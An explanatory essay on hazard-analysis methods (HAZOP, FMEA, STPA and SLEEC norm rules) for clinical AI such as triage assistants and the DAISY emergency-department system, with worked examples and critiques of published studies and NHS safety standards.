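Qi and colleagues doubted that existing guidewords were enough for a component that learns its behaviour from data. In 2022 they proposed HILLS, a hierarchical version of HAZOP, and tried it on an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. They analysed the system at three levels: the whole robot, the process of developing the network, and the network's internal parts.

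The familiar guidewords worked as usual for the whole robot. When Qi and colleagues applied "no" to the robot's action, they identified a failure in which the robot doesn't respond and drifts off course in the current, perhaps because its camera has sent no data. At the development level, they redefined "more" and "less" to mean amounts of data. They also added five guidewords for the two machine-learning levels: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). When they applied "wrong" to the labelling of training images, they identified mistakes by the people labelling and low accuracy in the network, and recommended checking the labels.

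The five added guidewords seem most useful for the development process, which consists of definite steps that people can get wrong. They reveal less about the network itself. For example, one line of the analysis lists "wrong extracting" as the deviation, wrong outputs as the consequence and a badly chosen setting as the cause, which is not much more informative than saying that the network may make mistakes. "Perturbed" probably adds the most, because none of the traditional guidewords would make an analyst think of an attacker. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guidewords is quite subjective, which matters because their method's links between levels work only in the ideal case where analysts chose identical words.

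Around the same time, an overlapping group of researchers put an extended HAZOP to more quantitative use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined it with fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes and their probabilities. They wanted to turn a safety target for a whole system into requirements for its machine-learning components. For a classifier, they estimated the probability that it misclassifies a randomly chosen input.

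Aftab's 2025 thesis takes the simpler approach of keeping the SHARD and HAZOP guidewords unchanged and treating machine learning as a source of *causes*. For the confusion of units, it records the cause as a lack of examples with imperial units in the training data. Aftab also provides a catalogue of failure modes that analysts can consult when they fill in the causes, and applied SHARD in this way to a cataract follow-up agent that British hospitals already use.

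This seems more practical for a health service that licenses a language model from a supplier. Its analysts usually can't see the training data or labels, so they have little to apply HILLS's development guidewords to. They can still ask what would happen if the model's reply were missing, late or wrong, and add any resulting requirements to their own prompt or tests, even if they don't know why the model fails.

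### What the results depend on

People have criticised HAZOP for relying on the judgement of whoever carries it out. Guiochet accepts that the success of a study depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how well the team works together. The figures from the three robot projects give some idea of how much analyses can vary. A different analyst analysed each project, and Guiochet considers them nearly equal in complexity. The deviations in the table are for messages in sequence diagrams.

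| Project | Messages | Deviations considered | Deviations given a meaning | Deviations with a recommendation | Hazards found in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS (factory robot) | 91 | 1,397 | 589 (42%) | 274 | 21 |
| MIRAS (walking frame) | 52 | 676 | 163 (24%) | 85 | 16 |
| SAPHARI (factory robot) | 122 | 2,196 | 87 (4%) | 36 | 28 |

The two factory robots were similar, but one analyst gave a meaning to 42% of the deviations and the other to only 4%. Yet the second study produced the longer list of hazards. Perhaps the first analyst recorded the same problem many times, or the second was quicker to dismiss a deviation. We can't tell from these figures, because each analyst studied a different robot. A better test would be to have several analysts study the same system separately.

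A careless analyst is less likely to miss a hazard that appears many times. In MIRAS, a fall caused by the robot came up 98 times in the HAZOP-UML tables, so an analyst could have overlooked most of those lines and still recorded it. But the robot getting in the way of medical staff, the kind of hazard a structured method most needs to find, came up only once, so an analyst who overlooked that line would have missed it.

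HAZOP-UML lets one analyst do most of the work because the diagrams already contain what the experts know. The analyst lists any assumptions, and experts check them afterwards. This saves the experts' time, but they have fewer chances to notice something they left out of the diagrams than they would in a meeting where someone keeps asking "what if this came late?"

Guiochet writes that the whole study relies on the choice of parameters, and that no systematic method exists for adapting the guidewords to a new field. He partly addresses this by taking the parameters from UML diagrams. This also kept the work manageable, since each of the three studies took less than half a person-month. But the diagrams leave out surroundings such as lighting, which Guiochet notes can change both the deviations and their consequences in an otherwise identical scenario. In triage, a sequence diagram wouldn't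 show that the patient is sitting next to the partner who injured her. All her messages could arrive on time and in order, and no guideword applied to them would lead an analyst to ask whether she can answer freely.

A more basic objection is that a HAZOP, as Qi and colleagues put it, assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the intended design. The insulin agent shows how this assumption can fail. Aftab notes that some women can control gestational diabetes with diet and exercise, without insulin. Suppose one of them asks the agent for a dose. She gives the right trimester and her weight in kilograms, and the agent calculates correctly. Every message is as the design intended, but she gets a dose for a drug that nobody has prescribed for her.

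Guidewords can catch this if the intent includes the right conditions. If the team had written that a clinician must already have prescribed insulin, applying "no" to that condition would have led them to this patient's case. But somebody has to think of the condition, so clinicians need to help describe the task as well as review the finished table.

Having to know the intent also helps a team find unstated requirements. Before the team can decide whether an onset time is late, it must agree on when the assistant needs it, and its members may find that they had assumed different things. A generative agent's written design may be little more than a prompt, so the team has to agree on much more of the intent before it can apply the first guideword.

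## Unsafe actions and component failures: STPA and FMEA

A HAZOP starts from what the design intends, so it can miss the possibility that the woman gets a correctly calculated dose of insulin that nobody prescribed. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and identifies how each one can fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the outcomes that stakeholders can't accept and identifies how the people and software in charge could let them happen, even when every part works.

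### FMEA and the risk priority number

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe how hospitals use FMEA. A team drawn from several professions picks a process, usually a risky one, and draws it as a flowchart. The team lists the ways in which each step can fail, with causes and effects, and then scores every failure mode on three scales, usually from 1 to 10:

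- severity (*S*): how serious the resulting injury could be
- occurrence (*O*): how often the failure is likely to happen
- detection (*D*): how hard the failure is to notice in time, with 10 the hardest

The product *S* × *O* × *D* is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. The team uses it to decide which failures to deal with first, and recommends changes to prevent them or make them less likely.

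FMEA suits a pipeline agent, which has a definite list of components. The table shows two rows from an invented FMEA of a triage assistant.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | *S* | *O* | *D* | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug lookup | Does not recognise a brand name for warfarin | The assistant tells a patient with a head injury to rest at home | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Appointment booking | Offers a slot that someone else has just taken | The patient has to ring the clinic and rebook | 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 |

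The two failures get the same score, although the first could kill someone and the second wastes a few minutes. If the team decided that the drug error was slightly easier to notice and lowered its *D* from 8 to 7, its score would drop to 126 and the team would fix the booking problem first.

These scales are only ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. On the hospital teams' occurrence scale, 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant about once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 therefore makes a failure six times as frequent and raises the risk priority number by 60%. Going from 8 to 9 makes it about nine times as frequent but raises the number by only 12.5%.

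Shebl and colleagues describe further oddities from an earlier critique. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and one of them, the number 120, can come from 24 different combinations of scores. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points if the other two scores are both 8, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

Teams also disagree about what counts as a high score. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of FMEA in hospital care for children, includes studies with cutoffs of 65, 150 and 212.5. The study with the lowest cutoff used a shorter severity scale, but the other two cutoffs differ enough that one hospital could treat a failure as "high-risk" and another could treat the same failure as routine.

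Car manufacturers have partly dealt with this. Their older practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number (Quality Digest, 2020). A joint handbook from the American industry group AIAG and its German counterpart then replaced that number with a rating called "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). Teams look up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Hospitals have been slower to change. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a 2026 project on the handling of surgical specimens, still multiplies the three scores.

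A better formula would not help with failures that the team never listed. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing, and compared the results with three years of incident reports. Neither team had identified the types of failure behind 9 of the 22 relevant incidents, and 7 of those 9 were omitted doses. The sample is small, and staff don't report every incident. Still, a missed dose is an ordinary failure, and an analyst who applied the guideword "no" to the step of giving the drug would have had to consider it.

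### Accidents in which nothing fails

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but it was not in the software requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

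No part of the lander broke, so an analyst checking each part for breakdowns could have found them all reliable. Slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, call such cases "unsafe but not unreliable" and list STPA as the method for them. FMEA, by contrast, also finds failures that are "unreliable but not unsafe", such as the double-booked appointment.

STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or software, takes control actions that affect a process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its actions using a process model, its current picture of the process. In the lander's case, this model represented the spacecraft as being on the ground.

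The analysis has four steps:

1. Stakeholders name the losses that they can't accept. Analysts then define the hazards that would lead to those losses in the worst conditions.
2. Analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they get. Controllers with more authority go nearer the top.
3. For each control action, analysts ask whether it could lead to a hazard in four ways: the controller doesn't take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The answers are the unsafe control actions.
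4. Analysts work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a sound action might have no effect.

The third step resembles a guideword analysis, but the analyst applies the prompts to decisions and must link each answer to a hazard. There are far fewer decisions than messages in a conversation.

### When to advise emergency care

The triage assistant in this example is invented. Its stakeholders name two losses: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury (L-1), and other patients wait longer for emergency care (L-2). The analysts derive two hazards:

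- H-1: a patient who needs emergency care is not on the way to it [L-1]
- H-2: a patient who does not need emergency care is on the way to it [L-2]

Neither hazard mentions the assistant. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components or causes at this stage, because analysts who start with "the assistant misunderstands a symptom" may overlook everything else that could keep a patient at home.

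The health service is at the top of the control structure and sets the assistant's instructions. The assistant advises the patient, who decides whether to go. Feedback goes back up to the assistant as the patient's answers, and to the service as transcripts. Leveson and Thomas point out that just drawing the diagram can expose a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. Here, the health service gets no feedback from the emergency department, so it never learns what was wrong with the people it sent there.

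The table takes one control action, "advise emergency care", through the four questions. Inverting each unsafe action gives a requirement.

| Question | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given? | The assistant does not advise emergency care when a patient who takes a blood thinner has hit her head [H-1] | Advise emergency care for any patient who takes a blood thinner and has hit their head, whenever in the conversation the two facts emerge |
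| Given needlessly? | The assistant advises emergency care when the patient has a cold and no warning signs [H-2] | Do not advise emergency care for conditions that clinicians have agreed are safe to manage at home, unless there is a warning sign |
| Given too late? | The assistant asks 14 more questions before advising emergency care when the patient's first message describes crushing chest pain [H-1] | Once the answers meet a criterion for emergency care, give that advice before asking anything else |
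| Stopped too soon? | The assistant withdraws its advice when the patient plays down chest pain that has not changed [H-1] | Keep to the advice unless the patient reports a fact that removes the clinical reason for it |

Every entry in the middle column includes a context, because advice to go to hospital is safe in some situations and unsafe in others. The context has to be the patient's real condition, even if the assistant has recorded something different. If the first entry read "when the assistant has recorded a blood thinner", it would leave out the woman on warfarin, who answered no when asked about blood thinners.

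The second requirement is unfinished because clinicians still have to agree on the conditions. Leveson and Thomas leave similar gaps in their examples, such as a requirement that an aircraft's automatic brakes engage within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of touchdown. These gaps are useful because the team can see which decisions it still has to make.

The last question applies only to actions that go on for some time, and advice arguably ends once the assistant has given it. The analysts could reach the same requirement by treating "withdraw the advice" as a separate control action. That action is unsafe while the patient still needs emergency care.

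### Why the assistant might back down

Suppose that the patient with chest pain replies, "It's probably just heartburn, and I'd rather not make a fuss." Leveson and Thomas provide a list of general causes, which could lead the analysts to scenarios like these:

- The rules for choosing an action are flawed. The prompt tells the assistant to respect patients' preferences and makes no exception for emergencies.
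- The process model is wrong. The assistant treats "probably just heartburn" as a report that the pain has changed, when it is only the patient's opinion.
- Feedback is missing. The patient has nobody to look after her children tonight, and the assistant never asks why she is reluctant.
- The action has no effect. The assistant keeps to its advice and the patient agrees, but she has no car and the buses have stopped.

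Each scenario needs a different remedy. A firmer prompt would address the first but would not help the patient without a car. To help her, the assistant would have to ask how she plans to get to hospital and tell her when to call an ambulance. The assistant has made no mistake in her case, so an FMEA of its components would give analysts no reason to think of that scenario.

STPA also suits a generative agent better than FMEA does. The language model is a single component, and a failure mode such as "writes a bad reply" is too vague to be much use to an analyst. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) notes that a close relative of FMEA begins with a list of failure modes, and describes its use in AI as uncommon. STPA needs only a list of the decisions that the assistant can make, which is short even though the number of possible replies is endless. But someone must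 still decide which replies count as a given action. For example, "You might want to get that looked at tonight" may or may not count as advice to seek emergency care, and two patients could read it differently.

### A published analysis of clinicians working with AI

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that suggests a diagnosis to a clinician. In the control structure diagram, the clinician runs the software, asks it for clarification, verifies the result and makes the final diagnosis. A module inside the software explains the result, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced it. The analysis excludes poor data and algorithmic failures, and the diagram shows the patient and the treatment only for context.

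Starting from four losses and five hazards, the researchers examined five control actions and found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. The unsafe actions include a clinician not adequately checking the software's diagnosis, a clinician disregarding its recommendations entirely, and an explanation that is incomplete or unclear. In one loss scenario, nothing malfunctions, but the clinician misreads a technically correct explanation because it doesn't match how they think about the case.

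The researchers condensed these findings into six guidelines for designers:

- make explanations clear and clinically relevant
- show the system's status and its confidence in the diagnosis
- let clinicians ask for further explanation
- discourage both too much trust and too little
- point out conflicts between explanations
- avoid overloading the clinician with information

A table links each guideline to the unsafe actions that motivated it and to a feature of a prototype interface. For example, it traces reminders to verify the diagnosis to clinicians trusting the software too much.

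The validation covered much less than the guidelines, and no clinician tried the prototype. The researchers used 40 images of moles and melanomas to test whether disagreement between explanation methods could warn that a case needs a closer look. Two methods that highlight regions of an image had an average overlap of 0.13, where 1 means the regions are identical. Two methods that explain a result through medical concepts agreed more, with an average similarity of 0.70. Hagiwara and colleagues count 0.4 or less as low agreement. In their example, the software confidently labels an unusual mole as a melanoma, and an overlap of 0.363 prompts the clinician to review the case.

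That threshold would make the warning almost useless for the highlighting methods. With a mean of 0.13 and the reported variance of 0.01, at least four in five images must score below 0.4, and the 0.363 in the example is far above average. Clinicians would see the warning on nearly every image and would probably learn to ignore it. The study also doesn't report whether the software was wrong more often when the methods disagreed, and the warning is useful only if it was. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the diagnosis is wrong, that several methods can agree on the same error, and that studies with clinicians are still needed. The guidelines are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that they make anyone safer.

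The choice of hazards also limited what the analysis could discover. The first hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system. By the handbook's criteria, this is a cause rather than a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give "operator is distracted" as an example of the same common mistake. A hazard would be something like "a patient with melanoma is going without treatment". Because the researchers had listed overreliance as a hazard in the first step, the third step was bound to produce it.

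### What depends on the analysts

FMEA remains useful for parts that break. If the drug lookup goes offline for ten minutes a week, a team doing an FMEA will ask what the assistant does during the outage. Analysts using STPA can also identify the outage as the cause of an unsafe action, but only once they have worked down to that level of detail.

STPA also does not estimate likelihood. It deliberately considers the worst case, and analysts can rank its results only by the losses they lead to. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that even a small system, with 5 components and 20 control actions, could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the method as labour-intensive and mainly used in fields such as aviation, where lives are at stake. *Who Analyses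 the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Leveson and Thomas, STPA's leading proponents, claim instead that it takes much less time and money than the older methods and finds more. Some researchers now give part of the work to language models.

A more serious weakness is that every result depends on which losses people list and how they draw the control structure. *E-LENS* (2025) points out that a loss can be a loss of fairness or reputation as well as an injury. But if the stakeholders of a triage service list only deaths and delays, nothing in the analysis will lead anyone to check whether the assistant might reveal a pregnancy to someone who shares the patient's phone. The list also depends on who the stakeholders are. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a 2026 STPA of a radiotherapy system, medical physicists and radiation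 therapists defined the losses, and the physicists leading the analysis then drew the control structure. They know the machine well, but a patient might have named a loss that they did not.

Proponents such as Leveson and Thomas reply that the method is iterative. If analysts find an unsafe action that leads to none of the listed hazards, they have probably missed a hazard and should go back and add it. They can also work from an incomplete control structure, because later steps help reveal missing feedback and controls. For example, if analysts mistake a control action for feedback, they will skip it in the third step but find the same problem in the fourth, when they ask what happens if feedback is late or absent. Leveson and Thomas also call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete".

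The fourth step has no such guarantee and has relied more on the analyst's skill. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to let reviewers look for gaps.

These replies are convincing for mistakes within the diagram. But even if the four types cover every way a listed action can be unsafe, they don't help with an action nobody listed. Adding a hazard later also depends on an analyst noticing a problem that no listed loss covers. In the earlier example of the patient whose violent partner is sitting next to her, STPA can work well if the analysts draw the partner as a second controller, who can read her messages and stop her leaving the house. They would then ask what happens when his instructions conflict with the assistant's advice, and whether the assistant could get any feedback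 that he is there. If they leave him out, every answer she types will look to them like ordinary feedback from a patient.

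## Social, legal and ethical requirements that clinicians and patients leave unsaid

In an invented example, a triage kiosk in a crowded waiting room asks a man aloud whether he has noticed blood in his urine. He says yes, the kiosk assigns him the right level of urgency, and he sees a doctor soon enough. Most people would say he was treated badly, but the kiosk did not injure him or delay his care. A team that looks only for causes of injury and delay has no reason to record the problem.

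STPA would cover a loss of privacy only if the stakeholders had listed it at the outset, and regulators may not prompt them to. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cautious optimism* that the approval of medical AI usually focuses on safety, clinical performance and efficacy far more than on social and cultural harm. They questioned 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. All 20 had concerns about such harm. Their concerns included loss of autonomy, discrimination, and exclusion by language or disability.

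These requirements also affect physical safety indirectly, because the next man in the queue has heard the question and may decide not to mention the blood in his own urine.

### From a principle to a rule

Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere call these norms SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how to turn them into rules that a machine can follow. Their example is a robot that helps people to dress at home. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers work through five stages:

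1. They choose the principles that matter for this system, such as autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm, from sources that include law, ethical theory, professional codes and custom.
2. They find a practical stand-in, or proxy, for each principle and match it to something the system can do. Consent is a proxy for autonomy, for example, and the robot can obtain it through voice recognition. These matches suggest preliminary rules.
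3. They look for concerns, which are ways in which following a rule could violate a principle.
4. Where two principles conflict, they decide which matters more in that situation and add an exception to the rule.
5. They record which principles the longer rule helps and harms, then take it back to the third stage. They stop when another round would add nothing useful.

### What each "unless" brings out

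One preliminary rule for the dressing robot protects the user's autonomy. The table shows how it grows.

| Rule so far | Concern | Exception added |
|---|---|---|
| When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them | People outside could see the user undressed | Unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why |
| The same rule with the first exception | The refusal could upset the user badly | Unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains |

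A good carer would consider both concerns without having read a rule about them. Because the instruction to open the curtains was specific, the stakeholders could object to it, and each objection became a requirement.

Each exception leads to further requirements. The robot has to detect whether the user is undressed, probably with a camera, so the team must decide what happens to the video. Detecting distress from a user's face or voice may create a legal duty to tell the user, and Townsend and colleagues add a rule for that.

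The finished rule is still questionable. If a highly distressed, undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them, even if something other than the closed curtains caused the distress. A carer would probably offer a dressing gown first. The stakeholders had compared opening the curtains with leaving them closed, and the five stages would not necessarily have led them to a third option.

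### Checking the rules against each other

When lawyers, carers and engineers each contribute rules, some of the rules may contradict each other. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a formal language that lets software check for this. A rule has the form "when X happens, do Y within a certain time, unless Z". If several exceptions apply at once, the last one decides what the system does. The software looks for four main problems:

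- conflict: the system can't always obey two of the rules together
- redundancy: a rule adds nothing, because other rules already imply it
- insufficiency: the rules allow something that stakeholders have listed as unacceptable
- over-restrictiveness: the rules prevent something that the system is supposed to do

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman, 2024) recommends resolving conflicts between rules before running the other checks. Those checks ignore any situation in which the system cannot obey all the rules, so the rules would appear to prevent a harm that can still occur there.

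Calinescu and colleagues give an example from ALMI, a robot that supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

If a woman falls at noon and refuses help, the robot must not call for help until after 12:04. But if the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03, so it can't obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute.

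The second rule is also over-restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never call for help when someone is unconscious and urgently needs it. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. To follow it, the robot needs a new way to check for responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer. A triage assistant that needs permission to send a summary to the hospital could have the same flaw, because a patient who collapses mid-conversation can't give it.

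The one-minute ban removes the contradiction, but it's an odd way to respect a refusal, because the rules allow the call once the minute is over. If the stakeholders had listed "calls support after the user has refused" as unacceptable, the repaired rules would fail the check for insufficiency. A more natural rule would let a fire override a refusal. But under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the system evaluates an "unless" condition at the moment of the triggering event, so an alarm that sounded a minute after the fall would come too late to lift the ban. This is much the same gap as in the warfarin case. Calinescu and colleagues describe giving the alarm priority when the robot is running, but the rules they print don't include that priority.

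The checks also depend on the information people give the software. Someone had to specify that helping an unconscious person was part of the robot's purpose, and that unconscious people can't assent. Feng and colleagues used a language model to suggest missing facts of this kind, such as which pairs of actions can't happen together. It made 103 suggestions across nine systems, and reviewers, including an ethicist and a lawyer, accepted only 53.

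### DAISY and what clinicians wanted from it

One of the nine systems was DAISY, a prototype for emergency departments developed by the University of York and the local hospital trust. A patient who agrees to use it enters personal details, the affected body part and symptoms on a screen. DAISY then guides them through measuring their temperature, blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and blood oxygen. An algorithm compares the answers with rules written by clinicians and produces a report of possible diagnoses, tests and early treatments, which a clinician can accept, change or reject. University of York's *DAISY* explains that the team chose fixed rules to make the system's decisions transparent. DAISY is not meant for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, according to University of Toronto's *DAISY (The Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted ED Triage)*, an entry in a repository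 of normative requirements.

*Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage* (Townsend, Plant and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with nine NHS practitioners about a planned AI system for emergency triage. Most liked the idea, mainly because it could save time, but they also described parts of triage that a list of the system's functions would leave out.

Several practitioners said they could tell a patient was seriously ill by looking, even when every measurement was normal. One said the quiet patients are often the sicker ones. Nobody schedules this visual check, because it happens while a nurse takes the patient's blood pressure. If patients take their own blood pressure, the check may not happen, so a hospital that uses DAISY may need a rule that someone on staff sees each patient within a certain time.

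Other requests would be easier to turn into rules. Practitioners wanted the system to give reasons for a diagnosis, and one said patients should be told regularly how long they will wait. They also mentioned strong accents, hearing loss and patients who don't speak English. One pointed out that a curtain round a bed "does not magically block out all the sound", so a system that asks its questions aloud would need a private room.

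Reassurance is more difficult. One practitioner called it the biggest intervention that staff give. DAISY could display a comforting sentence, but the practitioner meant a promise that somebody will deal with the problem, and only staff can keep that promise.

### Four of DAISY's rules

DAISY has 26 SLEEC rules, separate from the clinical rules that suggest diagnoses. Feng and colleagues print four of them, which say roughly this:

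- Rule 10: when DAISY meets a user, it examines their state.
- Rule 13: when DAISY meets a user, it identifies their trust in DAISY.
- Rule 16: when DAISY meets a user, it examines the patient within 30 minutes, unless the patient is stressed.
- Rule 19: when DAISY meets a user of a particular religion, it does not examine the patient, unless the user directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency.

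After the reviewers had accepted 15 relations between DAISY's actions and conditions, the software found four redundancies and five rules that caused a conflict whenever they applied. One of the five, Rule 10, sets no time limit, so DAISY would have to meet and examine the user at the same instant, which the accepted relations rule out. Adding "within 10 minutes" fixes the wording, but the team learns nothing new from it about how to treat patients.

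Rule 16 includes no action for DAISY to take when a patient is stressed, so it entitles stressed patients to nothing, although many people in an emergency department are stressed. Better wording would be "Unless the patient is stressed, in which case call a clinician", and DAISY's listed capabilities include requesting a clinician.

Rule 19 has no time limit either, so under Feng and colleagues' definitions it forbids the examination only at the instant of meeting, and DAISY could go ahead a minute later. Extending the ban to 30 minutes would make it conflict with Rule 16 for any calm, non-emergency patient of that religion who had given no other direction. The team would then have to decide what to offer these patients instead. It might also ask whether religion is the right trigger, since members of one religion differ in what they accept. If DAISY asked every patient whether they were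 comfortable with the examination, it would not have to assume the answer from their religion or record their religion for this purpose.

### The test on synthetic patients

In *Autonomous Emergency Triage Support System*, Ashaolu, Lyons and colleagues tested the clinical rules on 6,237 invented patient entries. They report that 81.74% of DAISY's reports were correct (16,995 out of 20,790), but don't explain why the total is larger than 6,237. It is exactly three and a third times the number of patients, so it may be a count of individual suggestions, with several in each report.

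If so, 3,795 suggestions were wrong, and the share of *patients* whose report contained an error could be from roughly 18% to 61%, depending on how the errors clustered. Such a count would also leave out any illness that DAISY should have suggested but didn't. The figure doesn't separate under-triage from over-triage either.

The 6,237 test patients were also less varied than that number suggests. In the published breakdown, the ages are consistent with an even spread over every year from 18 to 80, the temperatures are consistent with 11 values, and most other characteristics appear in a multiple of one-ninth of the entries. Nine basic cases, each repeated at 63 ages and 11 temperatures, would give exactly 6,237 entries. All the entries had oxygen saturation above 95%, and none had a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90, so the test shows little about how DAISY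 handles patients who are short of oxygen or in shock.

Ashaolu and colleagues attribute the errors to an incomplete set of rules and to the ranking system, because different terms often refer to the same or a similar illness. A clinician on the team wrote the test cases, and the team's medical expert graded the reports. Both could easily have overlooked a requirement that the whole team took for granted. The test also did not measure privacy, dignity or consent.

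### The hospital pilot

DAISY then underwent a feasibility study at Scarborough Hospital. The study's entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), records that 156 patients enrolled between February 2025 and March 2026. The study aimed to measure whether patients accepted DAISY, how long it took and how well its reports agreed with clinicians' opinions. The entry, last edited on 8 April 2026, contains no results.

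The study's results are unlikely to settle the practitioners' concerns, because the patients they had worried about, those who speak little English or struggle with screens, were probably underrepresented. Patients entered their symptoms in English on a silent touch screen. They had to be able to use the system, alone or with a carer's help, and the investigators could exclude anyone they considered unsuitable or too unwell.

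The pilot also had safeguards that an ordinary shift might lack. Patients gave informed consent, used a private cubicle and kept their place in the queue. According to York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY the robot assisted triage system*, only the clinician's diagnosis determined patients' treatment. A researcher stayed in the cubicle, ready to release a tight blood-pressure cuff or tell patients that the triage nurse had called them. Without the researcher, a patient behind a closed door might miss the call. Each safeguard may be an unstated requirement for routine use. The team could find many of these requirements by going through the study protocol and asking who would do each job after the pilot.

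### When stakeholders disagree

The practitioners disagreed about domestic abuse. One thought that patients might find it easier to tell a robot about it, while another expected an automated system to do badly in such cases. A hospital could test part of this disagreement by comparing how often patients disclose abuse to DAISY and to a nurse. But no study could settle whether privacy matters more than distress when a user wants the curtains open.

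Townsend and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that discussion may expose deeper disagreement and that people may have to accept some conflicts. They argue that consulting stakeholders makes the result legitimate even without consensus. But they rely on the stakeholders' "considered judgement" to decide which principle matters more, and give no procedure for a split vote. Calinescu and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem. They also regard cancelling a project as a positive outcome if stakeholders can't agree on its requirements. That is reasonable for a system that might do serious wrong, but cancelling it also has a downside if it would have shortened the wait for care.

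The stakeholders may not need to agree on matters of personal preference, because the system can ask the patient. Under one rule, the dressing robot chooses clothes by cultural preference "unless the user advises otherwise". Asking doesn't help when the patient is unconscious, or when she can't answer freely because of the person beside her.

The other objection is that no list of exceptions can cover every situation. Townsend and colleagues agree, and add that a rule that included every exception would be too long to learn or use. They propose stopping when another round would not increase confidence in the rule. However, a group can reach that point because its members have run out of ideas, as the missing dressing gown suggests. A group with more people who need help dressing might have thought of the gown.

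These gaps matter less if a team uses the rules as tests rather than relying on them to control everything the system does. A language model might suggest the dressing gown by itself, but it might also ignore a refusal. If a patient tells a triage assistant not to send her summary to the hospital and it sends the summary anyway, the team can record that as a failure, even if the team has not decided what the assistant should do when a patient is unconscious.

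## Hazard analysis of clinical conversational tools in practice

In England, the company that supplies a triage assistant to the NHS and the hospital that installs it must both look for hazards before any patient comes to harm. These duties come from DCB0129, the standard for manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160, the standard for organisations that use them. NHS Digital's *Terms and definitions* defines a health IT system broadly, covering any product that provides electronic information for health or social care. Both standards date from 2009, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both published in 2018.

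### What developers and hospitals must record

A clinical safety officer is responsible for the process. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's work may include hazard workshops and writing or reviewing a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The log lists the hazards with their causes, risk ratings and controls.

*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that the manufacturer must give its safety case report to the hospital. The report includes any controls that the manufacturer has left to the customer. For example, the maker of a triage assistant might assume that a nurse reads every flagged conversation within an hour. The hospital then has to assess its own circumstances, and may find that no nurse is free to do this at night.

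NHS England's pages differ on how binding the standards are. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes its guidance as "legally required", but according to the national review, health bodies must for now only "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. A duty to comply took effect on 7 July 2025, and since 5 February 2026 the law has allowed such a duty to cover IT suppliers too. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers. A public consultation on the revisions ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Every focus group held the year before had named gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI.

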